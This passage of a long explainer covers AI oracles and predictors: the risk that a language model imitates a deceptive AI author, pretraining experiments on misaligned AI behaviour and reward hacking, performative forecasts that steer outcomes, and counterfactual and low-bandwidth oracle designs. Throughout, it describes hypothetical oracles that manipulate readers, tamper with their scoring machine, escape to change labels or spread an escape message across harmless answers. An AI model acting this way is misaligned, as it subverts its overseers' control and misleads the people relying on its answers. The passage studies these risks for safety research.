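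Myopia might not be enough for safety either. Suppose a thousand copies of an oracle reason alike, and each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Each copy might then give a slightly worse answer to its own question, as part of a pattern that makes every copy's question easier. Rubi and Johannes raise this as a theoretical possibility and give no example of a real system that reasons this way.

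### Predicting authors who have aims

A predictor can produce the words of someone pursuing an aim without having any aims itself. Language models learn from text that people wrote to sell things, win arguments and get their way. To predict such text well, a model has to predict what the writers were trying to achieve.

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The model's "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead people to write text that developers then collect. In this comparison, a prompt is evidence about what kind of world would contain it, and the model predicts how the text would continue in such a world.

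The most likely author in that world may be an AI. An exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was almost certainly played by human champions, while one from 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. Hubinger and colleagues had an early GPT-3.5 model write an article about the future of AI, and it ended with a statement that an AI had written it. They caution that the model's additional training may have biased it towards this statement.

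More ambitious requests are more dangerous. Suppose a user asks for a complete solution to AI alignment, dated next year. The model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to human researchers finding one by then, and 1 in 1,000 to the existence of a powerful, deceptive AI, which would certainly publish a fake solution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the text comes from the deceptive AI is about 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001), or 91%, so the model's output will most likely be its prediction of what a deceptive AI would write. If the user asks for a result that humans have a 1 in 10 chance of producing, the probability falls to about 1%.

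A model much weaker than the AI it imitates could produce only a rough copy. Hubinger and colleagues think even a rough copy could be dangerous, just as it would be unwise to trust a person who was trying hard to do what a malign superintelligence would do. The danger presumably also depends on how well readers can check what the model writes.

One proposed remedy is to ask the model for less, and never for more than it can do. Developers could also keep AI-written text out of the training data, or users could describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories. Neither of these last two measures is certain to work, because a deceptive AI could manipulate humans into writing its text for it, and a description of future events cannot rule out an AI that already exists and could fake them.

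Despite these problems, Hubinger and colleagues considered careful use of predictors the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models. A capable predictor could be a plain model of the world, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent that predicts well only to get through training. Arguments that training produces deceptive agents usually assume that the intended goal is complicated, so some other goal is easier to learn. This assumption is weaker for predictors, because prediction is a simple goal for a system that already understands the world. Hubinger and colleagues' main reservation is that the model must also learn which stream of data it is predicting, which may not be simple.

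### Experiments with training text about AI

If a model imitates the AIs it has read about, stories of misbehaving AI might make it misbehave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more used the ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

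The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model had to decide whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

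| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' choices, and the good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. The bad examples raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the matching questions and not at all on the others, so the models may have learned how AIs act in particular situations without acquiring a general tendency. Both rates are also close to the 50% expected from random choice, so it is hard to tell whether they reflect a disposition or guessing. The effect of the good examples did carry over to new questions.

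Tice and colleagues then trained the models further, as chatbot developers do, and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model with bad examples did better than the ordinary one, possibly because it had learned to represent bad behaviour in a way that later training could target more easily. But some variants that received the bad examples only late in their initial training remained worse than the ordinary model.

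Tice and colleagues did not repeat their training runs, and their models were far less capable than leading models. Their questions measured what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, so they are relevant to predictors that imitate. They are less informative about agents, because the models had no tools and answered each question in a single step. The learners in the 2020 experiments also had no tools. They only made forecasts, recommended articles or played a simple game.

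Better training text may also fail to protect a model if later training rewards bad behaviour. In "emergent misalignment", a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not prevent this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a related remedy for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a task. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model about ten times as large as theirs. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. The documents did not stop reward hacking from causing emergent misalignment. The rewards that developers use after a model has learned to predict may therefore matter more than the text about AI in its training data.

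## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton told a story about a run on a bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is sound and could pay out much of its money at short notice. Then a false rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors believe the rumour and hurry to withdraw their savings. No bank holds enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so the withdrawals make the bank fail and the rumour come true.

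Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, notes that his bank was fictitious and that he mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination. His definition requires the belief to be false at first. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a page of definitions on LessWrong, is less strict. It counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance of the event, and as self-refuting if making it lowers that chance. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can clear the road if enough drivers stay at home.

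Both kinds of prediction are performative, meaning they change the probability of what they predict. The proof that proper scoring rules reward honesty therefore does not cover them. So people who consult an oracle about banks, elections or epidemics need to know whether a correct answer exists, and whether that answer gets the best score.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

Two papers published in 1954 argued that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, which some social scientists had thought impossible. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and a study of election forecasts by Herbert Simon both relied on a theorem about fixed points.

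Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of an event once someone has announced that its chance is *p*. The forecast *p* is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that it is still accurate after people have heard it and reacted. Such a forecast is a fixed point of *f*.

A formula from Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, can serve as an example. It describes an election in which a confident forecast makes the race closer, perhaps because the favourite's supporters don't bother to vote. For a candidate who would have a 90% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast, it reduces to:

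*f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 1.6(*p* − 0.5)²

| Announced chance of winning | Chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 50% |

If a pollster announces 90%, the chance before any forecast, the announcement changes the chance and the forecast is wrong by 26 points. A forecast of 77.7% is correct because announcing it makes the chance 77.7%. A graph with the announced chance along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side shows why a correct forecast must exist if the curve has no gaps. Forecasts are correct where the curve meets the diagonal, because the two chances are equal there. The curve can't be below the diagonal at 0% or above it at 100%, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to forecasts of several quantities at once.

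The theorem does not help anyone find the correct forecast. A pollster would have to know how voters react, or learn it by trial and error. For example, a pollster might announce a 90% chance and see it drop to 64%. If the pollster then announced 64% at the next election, the chance would rise to 87%. The forecasts would approach 77.7% only after many elections, and only if voters kept reacting in the same way.

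A correct forecast may not exist if people's reactions change abruptly. Suppose a manager asks an oracle for the chance that she will sign a contract, and has decided to prove it wrong. She will sign if the announced chance is below 50% and refuse otherwise. Every forecast is then inaccurate, because any number below 50% makes her certain to sign and any other number makes her certain to refuse. Under the logarithmic score, the oracle does best by announcing exactly 50%, which scores −0.69, although she is then certain to refuse. If her chance of signing instead fell continuously as the announced chance rose, a correct forecast would exist, however steep the fall.

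Votes come in whole numbers, so election results also move in jumps, but in a large electorate the jumps are tiny and some forecast will usually be very nearly correct. Economies are a harder case. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and concluded that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in principle in most cases where public forecasts defeat themselves.

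### The best score in a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, returned to the bank run, this time with a newspaper's AI making the forecast. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after the AI has announced *p* is:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

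The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper prints it. The table gives the expected logarithmic score for these and some other forecasts. The scores are calculated here from the formula, not taken from the paper.

| Announced chance of a run | Chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
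| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | −0.252 |
| 99% | 94.3% | −0.271 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same score, because the logarithmic score treats an event and its absence alike. The bank probably survives if the forecast is 10% and probably fails if it is 90%. Both forecasts are honest, and the score provides no incentive to choose the one depositors would want.

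The highest score of all goes to a forecast that is neither honest nor harmless. Announcing 97.3% raises the chance of a run to 93.7%, and the expected score is:

0.9373 ln 0.973 + 0.0627 ln 0.027 ≈ −0.026 − 0.226 = −0.252

This is the score-maximising prediction, the one with the best expected score once its own effect on the outcome is counted. It makes the chance of a run about 84 percentage points higher than it would have been after the honest forecast of 10%. A newspaper that only checked its AI's past accuracy might still find little to worry about, because the prediction is wrong by less than four points.

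The logarithmic score rewards this because it penalises both uncertainty about the event and the gap between the announced chance and the true one. At 90% there is no gap, and the penalty for uncertainty is 0.325. At 97.3% the penalty for uncertainty falls to 0.234, because a run is now closer to certain, while the gap adds 0.018. The forecaster gives up a little accuracy to make the event much easier to predict. The quadratic score, another common proper rule, penalises the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Under that rule, the best announcement in this example is 100%, though the true chance would be only 94.6%.

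Suppose a predictor ignores its own influence and announces whatever chance of a bank run its last announcement produced. If it starts at 50%, its forecasts fall to 48%, 45% and 41% and eventually settle at 10%. If it starts at 70%, they rise to 72%, 74% and 76% and settle at 90%. The forecasts become accurate either way, but whether the bank survives may depend on the starting point.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), who introduced the term "performative prediction" to machine learning, distinguish the two kinds of end point. A prediction is performatively optimal if no other prediction would score better once the effects of making each are counted, and performatively stable if no other would score better on the outcomes that this prediction produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points under a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule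 that gives the best expected score only to honest forecasts when forecasts have no effects. They think a predictor that settles on a stable prediction would probably be safer, because its output matches its own estimate and it does not select among fixed points to serve a goal. It is still unclear which kind of predictor ordinary training produces.

### Would a different scoring rule help?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem in the bank run example also arises with other formulas and scores. For any strictly proper scoring rule, they can construct a situation with exactly one correct forecast in which some other forecast scores better. This holds even if people's reactions are weak enough that changing the forecast by one point always changes the true chance by less than one point.

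Nor are such situations rare. If the reaction *f* is a smooth curve drawn at random from a broad class, the probability that the best-scoring report is also a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports of complete certainty. The reason is visible in the slope of the expected score. Under the logarithmic score, if a forecaster moves slightly away from a fixed point *p*, the expected score changes at the rate:

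*f*′(*p*) × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Here *f*′(*p*) is how fast the true chance changes with the announced one. A very small misreport loses almost nothing in accuracy, because the expected score under a proper scoring rule is flat at the honest report. But it also changes the chance of the event, and the resulting gain is proportional to the size of the misreport. At the bank's 90% fixed point, the expected score changes with the forecast at a rate of 0.64 × 2.20 ≈ 1.4, so a slightly higher forecast scores better. At 10% the rate is negative, so a slightly lower forecast scores better. The rate is zero only where the forecast has no influence or the honest answer is 50%.

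Chan reaches a similar conclusion for two specific reactions, even when the user can audit the forecaster and punish misreporting. In one, the chance of the event moves part of the way towards the forecast, as inflation might if people who expect it hurry to buy things. Suppose the chance is 70% and moves a fifth of the way towards any announced figure. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster maximises its expected score by announcing 76.7%, and the true chance becomes 71.3%. Adding a penalty equal to the squared gap between the announcement and 70% reduces the best announcement to 72.5%. Heavier penalties bring it closer to 70%, but never all the way.

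Chan's remedy is to make the score constant, like a fixed salary, and rely entirely on the audit. That could work for a human expert, but Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to make an audit penalize an algorithm. Chan also acknowledges that the model assumes the auditor can tell how far the forecast is from the true chance; an auditor who could do that reliably would have less need for the forecast.

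The size of the error is limited by how much the prediction influences the event. Let *L* be the largest number of points by which the true chance moves when the announced chance moves by one point. For an event that either happens or does not, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring report under the quadratic score is wrong by at most *L* times its distance from 50%. In Chan's example, *L* is 0.2 and the report is 26.7 points from 50%, so the bound is 5.3 points, which is exactly the error. For the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 22 points times *L*. An oracle with little influence on an event therefore gains little by misreporting its chance.

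These bounds concern the gap between the forecast and the true chance after the announcement. They constrain much less how far the forecast can move events. As *L* approaches 1, the best-scoring report can be almost 100 points from the only correct forecast and still be nearly accurate. Suppose 80% is the correct forecast for an event, but announcing a lower figure reduces the true chance by almost the same amount. Announcing nearly 0% is then almost accurate, and it can score better than announcing 80% because the outcome is close to certain.

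For two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as the user likes, provided the user knows a limit on *L*. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct grows exponentially with the announced probability. This makes it impractical, because it penalizes the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. A model trained this way might learn very little about probabilities near one-half. They also prove that every rule that guarantees very small errors has this defect.

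Such a rule would also give the forecaster a reason to favor one outcome for the bank. If the newspaper applied the exponential rule to the chance of a run, honest forecasts would score higher the more likely the run was, so a forecast close to 90% would score best. If it applied the rule to the chance that the bank survives, a forecast close to a 10% chance of a run would score best. Whoever writes the rule would therefore be choosing, perhaps without noticing, whether the bank is likely to survive.

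With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule, however impractical, can make the error arbitrarily small. For small *L*, the lowest limit any rule can place on the error is at least proportional to *L*. With two outcomes, a forecaster can only shift probability from one to the other, so a rule can heavily penalize every shift. With three, a forecaster can change the report in a direction that barely affects the score, and gains if people react to that change by making the outcome more predictable. This limit matters for oracles because many useful questions have more than two possible answers, such as which of five drugs will work best.

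To estimate typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly generated linear reactions and the quadratic score. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared gaps between announced and true probabilities. The average over 948 completed runs was 0.10, equivalent to two of the five probabilities being wrong by about seven percentage points each, in opposite directions, and the other three being correct. The result shows that sizeable errors do not require an unusual formula, but it does not show how large they would be in practice, because the reactions were not based on data about people.

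### How bad can a correct forecast be?

Insisting on fixed points would remove the inaccuracy, but a correct forecast can still produce a terrible outcome. Armstrong argued this in *Predicting perverse donors* (2019) with the story of a rich donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the gift, then tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than whatever amount the charity names.

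The only correct prediction is £0. If the donor gave £1 more than the predicted amount, up to the maximum, the only correct prediction would be £2,000,000. Neither result depends on the original cheque or on whether the donor adjusts the predicted amount by £100 or a penny. If the donor could also fine the charity, the correct prediction would be the largest possible fine. Armstrong concludes that a self-confirming prediction need not resemble what would have happened without it, and can be arbitrarily bad.

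Accepting approximate answers does not restore the connection. If a prediction within £1 counts as correct, every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 is a correct prediction, whatever the donor originally wrote on the cheque.

The example depends on the donor following the prediction almost pound for pound. This corresponds to *L* = 1, the value at which the bounds on distance from the fixed point break down. If the donor instead went only halfway from the original £1,000,000 to the predicted amount and then subtracted £1, the correct prediction would be £999,998. Even if the donor went 99% of the way, it would be £999,900. Correct forecasts can be far from the undisturbed outcome only if people follow them very closely or react to them out of proportion to their content.

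Armstrong admits that real donors rarely behave like his. People normally deliberate longer before donating. Self-fulfilling predictions do occur in politics, but often when the situation was already finely balanced. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company with yearly profits of $100,000 asks an AI for next year's figure. If the AI answers zero, the owner may assume a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the forecast true. If it answers ten million, the owner may search for the one project that could earn so much, cancel everything else and put all the money into it.

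Armstrong's most extreme case is a profit forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits can be split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, which spell "SUPERINT" when each number is replaced by the letter at that position in the alphabet. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then makes sure that the profit matches the forecast exactly. Armstrong stresses that the AI need not aim for this result. A system that knew enough and looked only for self-confirming numbers might find this one.

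A commenter replied that a simple predictor trained on past sequences could not find such answers, because nothing like them appears in its data. Armstrong agreed that a system with a long record of ordinary stock forecasts was unlikely to suddenly produce a manipulative one. He feared instead that a system might gradually learn which ordinary forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling and get better at influencing people. That would require training the system on the results of its own forecasts. Krueger and colleagues found selection effects in small systems that make this mechanism credible, but those effects involved nothing like a coded message.

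### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of AI agents, explored these problems in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). The machine learns to make accurate predictions about any subject, and people come to rely on it. Its developers realise that if it predicts that stocks will rise, investors will buy them and push prices up. A system scored only on whether its predictions come true gets as much credit for causing a rise this way as for foreseeing one that would have happened anyway.

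If someone often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow its answer, their behaviour becomes more regular and its predictions more confident. Nobody has to decide that this should happen, and the machine does not have to plan it, as in Kosoy's example of the predictor that drifts towards always announcing B.

If the trouble comes from a system that accounts for its own influence, an obvious remedy is to keep it from knowing that it exists. In response to the parable, John_Maxwell argued that a predictor might never recognize itself as the forecasting device in its model of the world. In a sequel, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, he explained why this ignorance might not be enough.

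His main example needs only a belief that some very accurate predictor exists. Suppose oracle A knows nothing about itself, but has learned that another machine, oracle B, is nearly always right. Someone asks A what will happen to a bank, and A expects the bank's director to consult B before making a decision. A's method is to draft a story about the future and revise it until every part is plausible:

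1. In the draft, B forecasts that the bank will survive.
2. The director hears this and takes more risks, so the bank fails. B has now made a wrong forecast, which A considers implausible.
3. A changes B's forecast to failure. The director responds by cutting risks, and the bank survives, so B is wrong again.
4. A goes on adjusting the story until B's forecast and the outcome agree, for example with B giving a particular probability of failure that turns out to be right after the director has heard it.

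A has now found a fixed point without representing itself. If B is another copy of A, or if A's answer reaches the director as though it came from B, A's forecast may help make the story come true. In the comments, John_Maxwell conceded that the process would not always work, because fixing one part of the story may spoil another. He still thought that a story with a correct forecast would be among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find it.

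Repeated use can have the same effect. If operators keep asking the same question, and the system's data include its last answer and people's response to it, the answers can move step by step towards a fixed point, as the bank forecasts did when they fell from 50% to 10%. Two systems that don't know about themselves could also move towards a fixed point together if they receive each other's forecasts. To hide a system from itself, operators would also have to hide its past answers, its copies and any other predictors that people trust. This would become harder as more of the data came from a world that had already reacted to AI forecasts.

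John_Maxwell suggested asking the oracle what would happen if people ignored its answer, and those of every other powerful predictor, and did nothing. This removes the effects of the oracle's own answer from the question. Several oracle designs develop this idea further.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

The same feedback can arise with simple statistical models that doctors might use to choose treatments. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that a model can harm patients when doctors act on its predictions, yet continue to predict well. They describe when this can happen but do not count how many patients have been harmed.

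A hypothetical hospital admits everyone with a certain infection to intensive care, and a model trained on its records correctly predicts survival for two groups of 100 patients each.

| Group | Predicted survival | Survival with intensive care | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Lower-risk | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Beds are scarce, so the hospital reserves intensive care for patients with a predicted survival of at least 50%. The records contain no untreated patients, so nobody notices that the high-risk group benefits most from treatment. The number of survivors in that group falls from 40 to 10.

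Researchers often judge such models by discrimination, the ability to tell patients who will survive from those who will not. A standard measure is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. This figure rises from 60% before the new policy to 77% afterwards because high-risk patients now die much more often, so the model scores better as a result of deaths it contributed to.

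Checking calibration would reveal a change, since the model would still predict 40% survival for a group in which only 10% survive. But the hospital might treat this as a technical fault and retrain the model on the new records. The model would then predict 10% for the high-risk group, the doctors would continue to withhold treatment, and 10% would survive. The forecast would now be a fixed point, and the decision not to treat these patients would look better justified than before to anyone who reads only the records.

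Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated before and after it is introduced is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed the distribution of outcomes. In the example, a prediction of 40% for high-risk patients stays calibrated only if 40% of them still survive. If the model had led doctors to a better treatment, more patients would survive and the old prediction would be too low. A hospital therefore can't use stable calibration as evidence that a model helps. It would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model, for instance in a trial where some wards use it and others don't.

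## Can an oracle be designed to have no reason to steer its readers?

John_Maxwell suggested asking an oracle what would happen if everyone ignored its answer. But however the question is worded, the oracle can still get a better score by influencing people if they read its answer before the outcome is known and that outcome determines the score.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs meant to remove this incentive. They assumed the worst about the oracle, reasoning that a design that is safe in that case should also be safe for weaker systems. In their model, the oracle is an arbitrarily intelligent agent that maximises its reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, after which it could collect the highest reward available.

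### The counterfactual oracle

If the operators always switched the oracle off before anyone read its answer and never rewarded it, it would have no reason to manipulate people, but no reason to be accurate either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle gets a reward only in the rare cases where nobody reads its answer:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit.
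2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
3. A random draw triggers an erasure event with some small probability, say 1%.
4. After an erasure, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true figure and scores the answer against it.
5. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero, the operators shut it down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is:

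*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I*_E equals 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the score is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². Let *m* be the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer, and *v* its variance in that case. The oracle's expected reward is then:

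P(E) × [−*v* − (*m* − *o*)²]

An unread answer cannot change *m* or *v*, so the oracle does best by answering *m*. The probability of erasure multiplies the whole expression, so making erasures rarer does not change the best answer. The oracle gains nothing by persuading people to release it, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever people read the answer.

A counterfactual oracle can answer some questions that have no correct public answer. For example, suppose a manager has decided to prove wrong any forecast she sees about whether she will sign a contract. The oracle would report the chance that she signs if she never sees a forecast.

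Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) analysed the design in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, and another from the state of the world to the reward. They proved that a system making a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward. An ordinary oracle has an incentive to control the state of the world, and it can do so through its answer.

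A counterfactual oracle's answer can affect its reward only when nobody reads it, and an unread answer has no effect on the world. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to steer its readers and the means to do so. This argument covers only one question, so it holds only for a myopic oracle, one that optimizes only its reward for the current question.

### The experiment with 26 companies

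Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit was:

0.7 × unread profit + 0.6 × forecast

For a company with an unread profit of 6, the formula gives these results:

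| Published forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.9 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The network learned only from erasure events, and its error in those cases fell to zero. It therefore forecast a profit of 6 for this company, but when it published that forecast, the company made 7.8. A network that learned from published forecasts instead would have raised its forecast from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.9, and on towards the self-confirming forecast of 10.5.

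The error on published forecasts did not fall to zero. The formula implies that even a perfectly trained network understates each company's actual profit by 30% of the unread profit. The experiment confirms that the design learns the intended quantity, but it does not test resistance to manipulation, because the network's only input is the identity of a company and it has no information about investors.

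### Forecasts of a world without the forecast

A counterfactual oracle's answer may mislead someone who wants to know what will actually happen. In the discussion thread *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant noted that the predictions can become arbitrarily wrong once people read them. Another replied that the effects would hopefully be small, since the oracle does not search for self-confirming answers. That is plausible for many questions, but the company forecasts were wrong by a large margin even though the network was not choosing its forecasts to influence anyone.

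For warnings, the oracle should describe what would happen without its forecast. Holtman (2021) observes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. For example, a forecast that a flood will kill 200 people succeeds if it leads the town to evacuate and so prevents the deaths.

An erasure can also change events. Investors who expect a forecast every quarter might take a blank screen as bad news and sell their shares. The oracle would then learn to predict profits after a blank screen has alarmed investors, rather than profits in a quarter when nobody expected a forecast. If erasures are rarer, people lose fewer answers, but each blank screen is more conspicuous.

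Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. The first oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, so it would do best by predicting what will happen after people read the second oracle's answer. If the second oracle publishes a profit forecast of 6, the first does best by answering 7.8.

The problem can arise without any such policy if several organisations run their own oracles. Suppose two investment firms each have a counterfactual oracle with a 1% chance of erasure, drawn separately. When the first firm's answer is erased, the second firm's answer is nearly always public, and investors react to it. If both oracles start by forecasting 6, the first learns to forecast about 7.8, the second then learns to forecast about 8.9, and the forecasts eventually settle near 10.4. This is close to the self-confirming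 forecast, even though neither oracle has influenced an outcome on which it was scored. The firms could prevent this by sharing one random draw, so that both answers are erased together, but every other influential forecaster would have to join them.

### Questions that somebody can score

After an erasure, a machine has to be able to score the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they must give the treatment and record the result after every erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read is limited by how well the unread ones are scored.

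In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to his two designs. His announcement, *Contest*, shows how to ask about funding research in a way that can be scored. The funders commit that, if they do not see the oracle's answer, they will choose two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare their results. They can then ask which team the oracle predicts will outperform others most consistently.

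According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best questions for a counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. Suppose a committee needs a month to write a technical report. If the oracle's answer is erased, the committee writes the report and a program measures how closely the oracle predicted it. Otherwise, people read the predicted report immediately. Once the oracle has learned to predict reports well, a 1% chance of erasure means that 100 reports take about one month of the committee's time instead of 100 months.

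This makes the oracle useful for questions that have no measurable answer in advance, but the prediction can't be expected to be better than the committee's own report. Armstrong judged Wei Dai's suggestions of this kind the most useful. Elsewhere, Wei Dai raised the concern that an oracle that cannot predict people exactly might instead predict a human-like agent whose values are not human.

### Supervised learning on unread answers

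In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) pointed out that the design is close to supervised learning, a standard method of machine learning. In this method, an algorithm compares a model's outputs with known correct answers, called labels, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. An erasure event means that a random draw has selected the current question as a training example. The label must come from a process that the model's output cannot affect, and the model keeps learning while people use it.

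The timing of the draw matters. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains a similar scheme that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described for overseeing AI systems. In that scheme, a question is chosen for training after the system has answered it. If the draw is unpredictable, the system cannot tell training questions from the rest, so it cannot behave well on those and differently on the others. Developers who train a model first and release it later do not have this assurance, because users' questions may differ from those in the training data.

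The assurance applies to average behaviour. An oracle that already aimed to escape would still try despite a 1% chance that a machine, rather than a person, would read its message. The scoring gives an oracle no reason to develop that aim, but it does not stop an oracle that has developed it in some other way.

Dai first thought that an oracle could not manipulate its reward if a simple, isolated program computed the distance between its answer and the label. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the program still runs on a physical machine, which a sufficiently capable system might tamper with. A model that optimizes for a small recorded error would behave in training exactly like one that optimizes for closeness to the label, as long as neither had a chance to tamper with the machine.

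Christiano replied that gradient descent would not favour tampering, because a model that set its recorded error to zero would stop changing. He saw this as a question about which aims a model acquires in training. Dai then noticed that even a model that wanted to match the label could do so by escaping and changing the label. A safe model would have to act as if it could not influence the label even when it could, and Dai called such a model "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

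Rare erasures also make learning slow. If 1% of answers are erased, an oracle needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers. A participant in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* worried that an untrained oracle might produce an escape message by accident during this period, though another thought the probability infinitesimal. Another concern raised in the thread was that a learning algorithm might wrongly learn from the zero rewards that good answers were worthless. Skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer would avoid this. Developers could also train the oracle on past data first and use erasures only to keep it up to date.

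### Erasure only in the oracle's model

Holtman's version doesn't actually erase any answers, so people can read all of them, but the oracle still chooses each one as if nobody will. The system learns a model of the world from its records and then makes an edited copy in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict the future in the edited copy and displays that answer in the real world.

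The difficulty is that the system must predict what happens when it publishes no forecast, a case that may never appear in its records. Suppose it has published forecasts of 6 and 8 for two similar companies, whose profits were 7.8 and 9. It could correctly infer that each extra point of forecast adds 0.6 to profit, and that a forecast of zero would lead to a profit of 4.2. But the profit with no forecast is 6, and the system could not infer this from the two results, because investors react differently to a forecast of zero than to no forecast at all.

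To estimate what happens without a forecast, Holtman suggests using records from times when people received an answer to some unrelated question. An answer about rainfall, for example, gives investors no more information about a company than a blank screen does. This works only if the oracle answers varied questions and people do not get similar forecasts elsewhere. Holtman also repeats the warning that the oracle's answer is hard to interpret if the people in the edited model would respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle.

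The approach also assumes that developers can build a system with separate parts for learning about the world and for choosing an answer, and can edit what passes between them. In a single large neural network, developers may not know which part to edit.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can choose. The operators write a list of answers they judge safe, and the oracle picks one. In the most extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that.

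The oracle's reward must depend on a single question. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together persuade someone to release it. A user can extract a whole file one bit at a time in the same way, but here the oracle would assemble the message.

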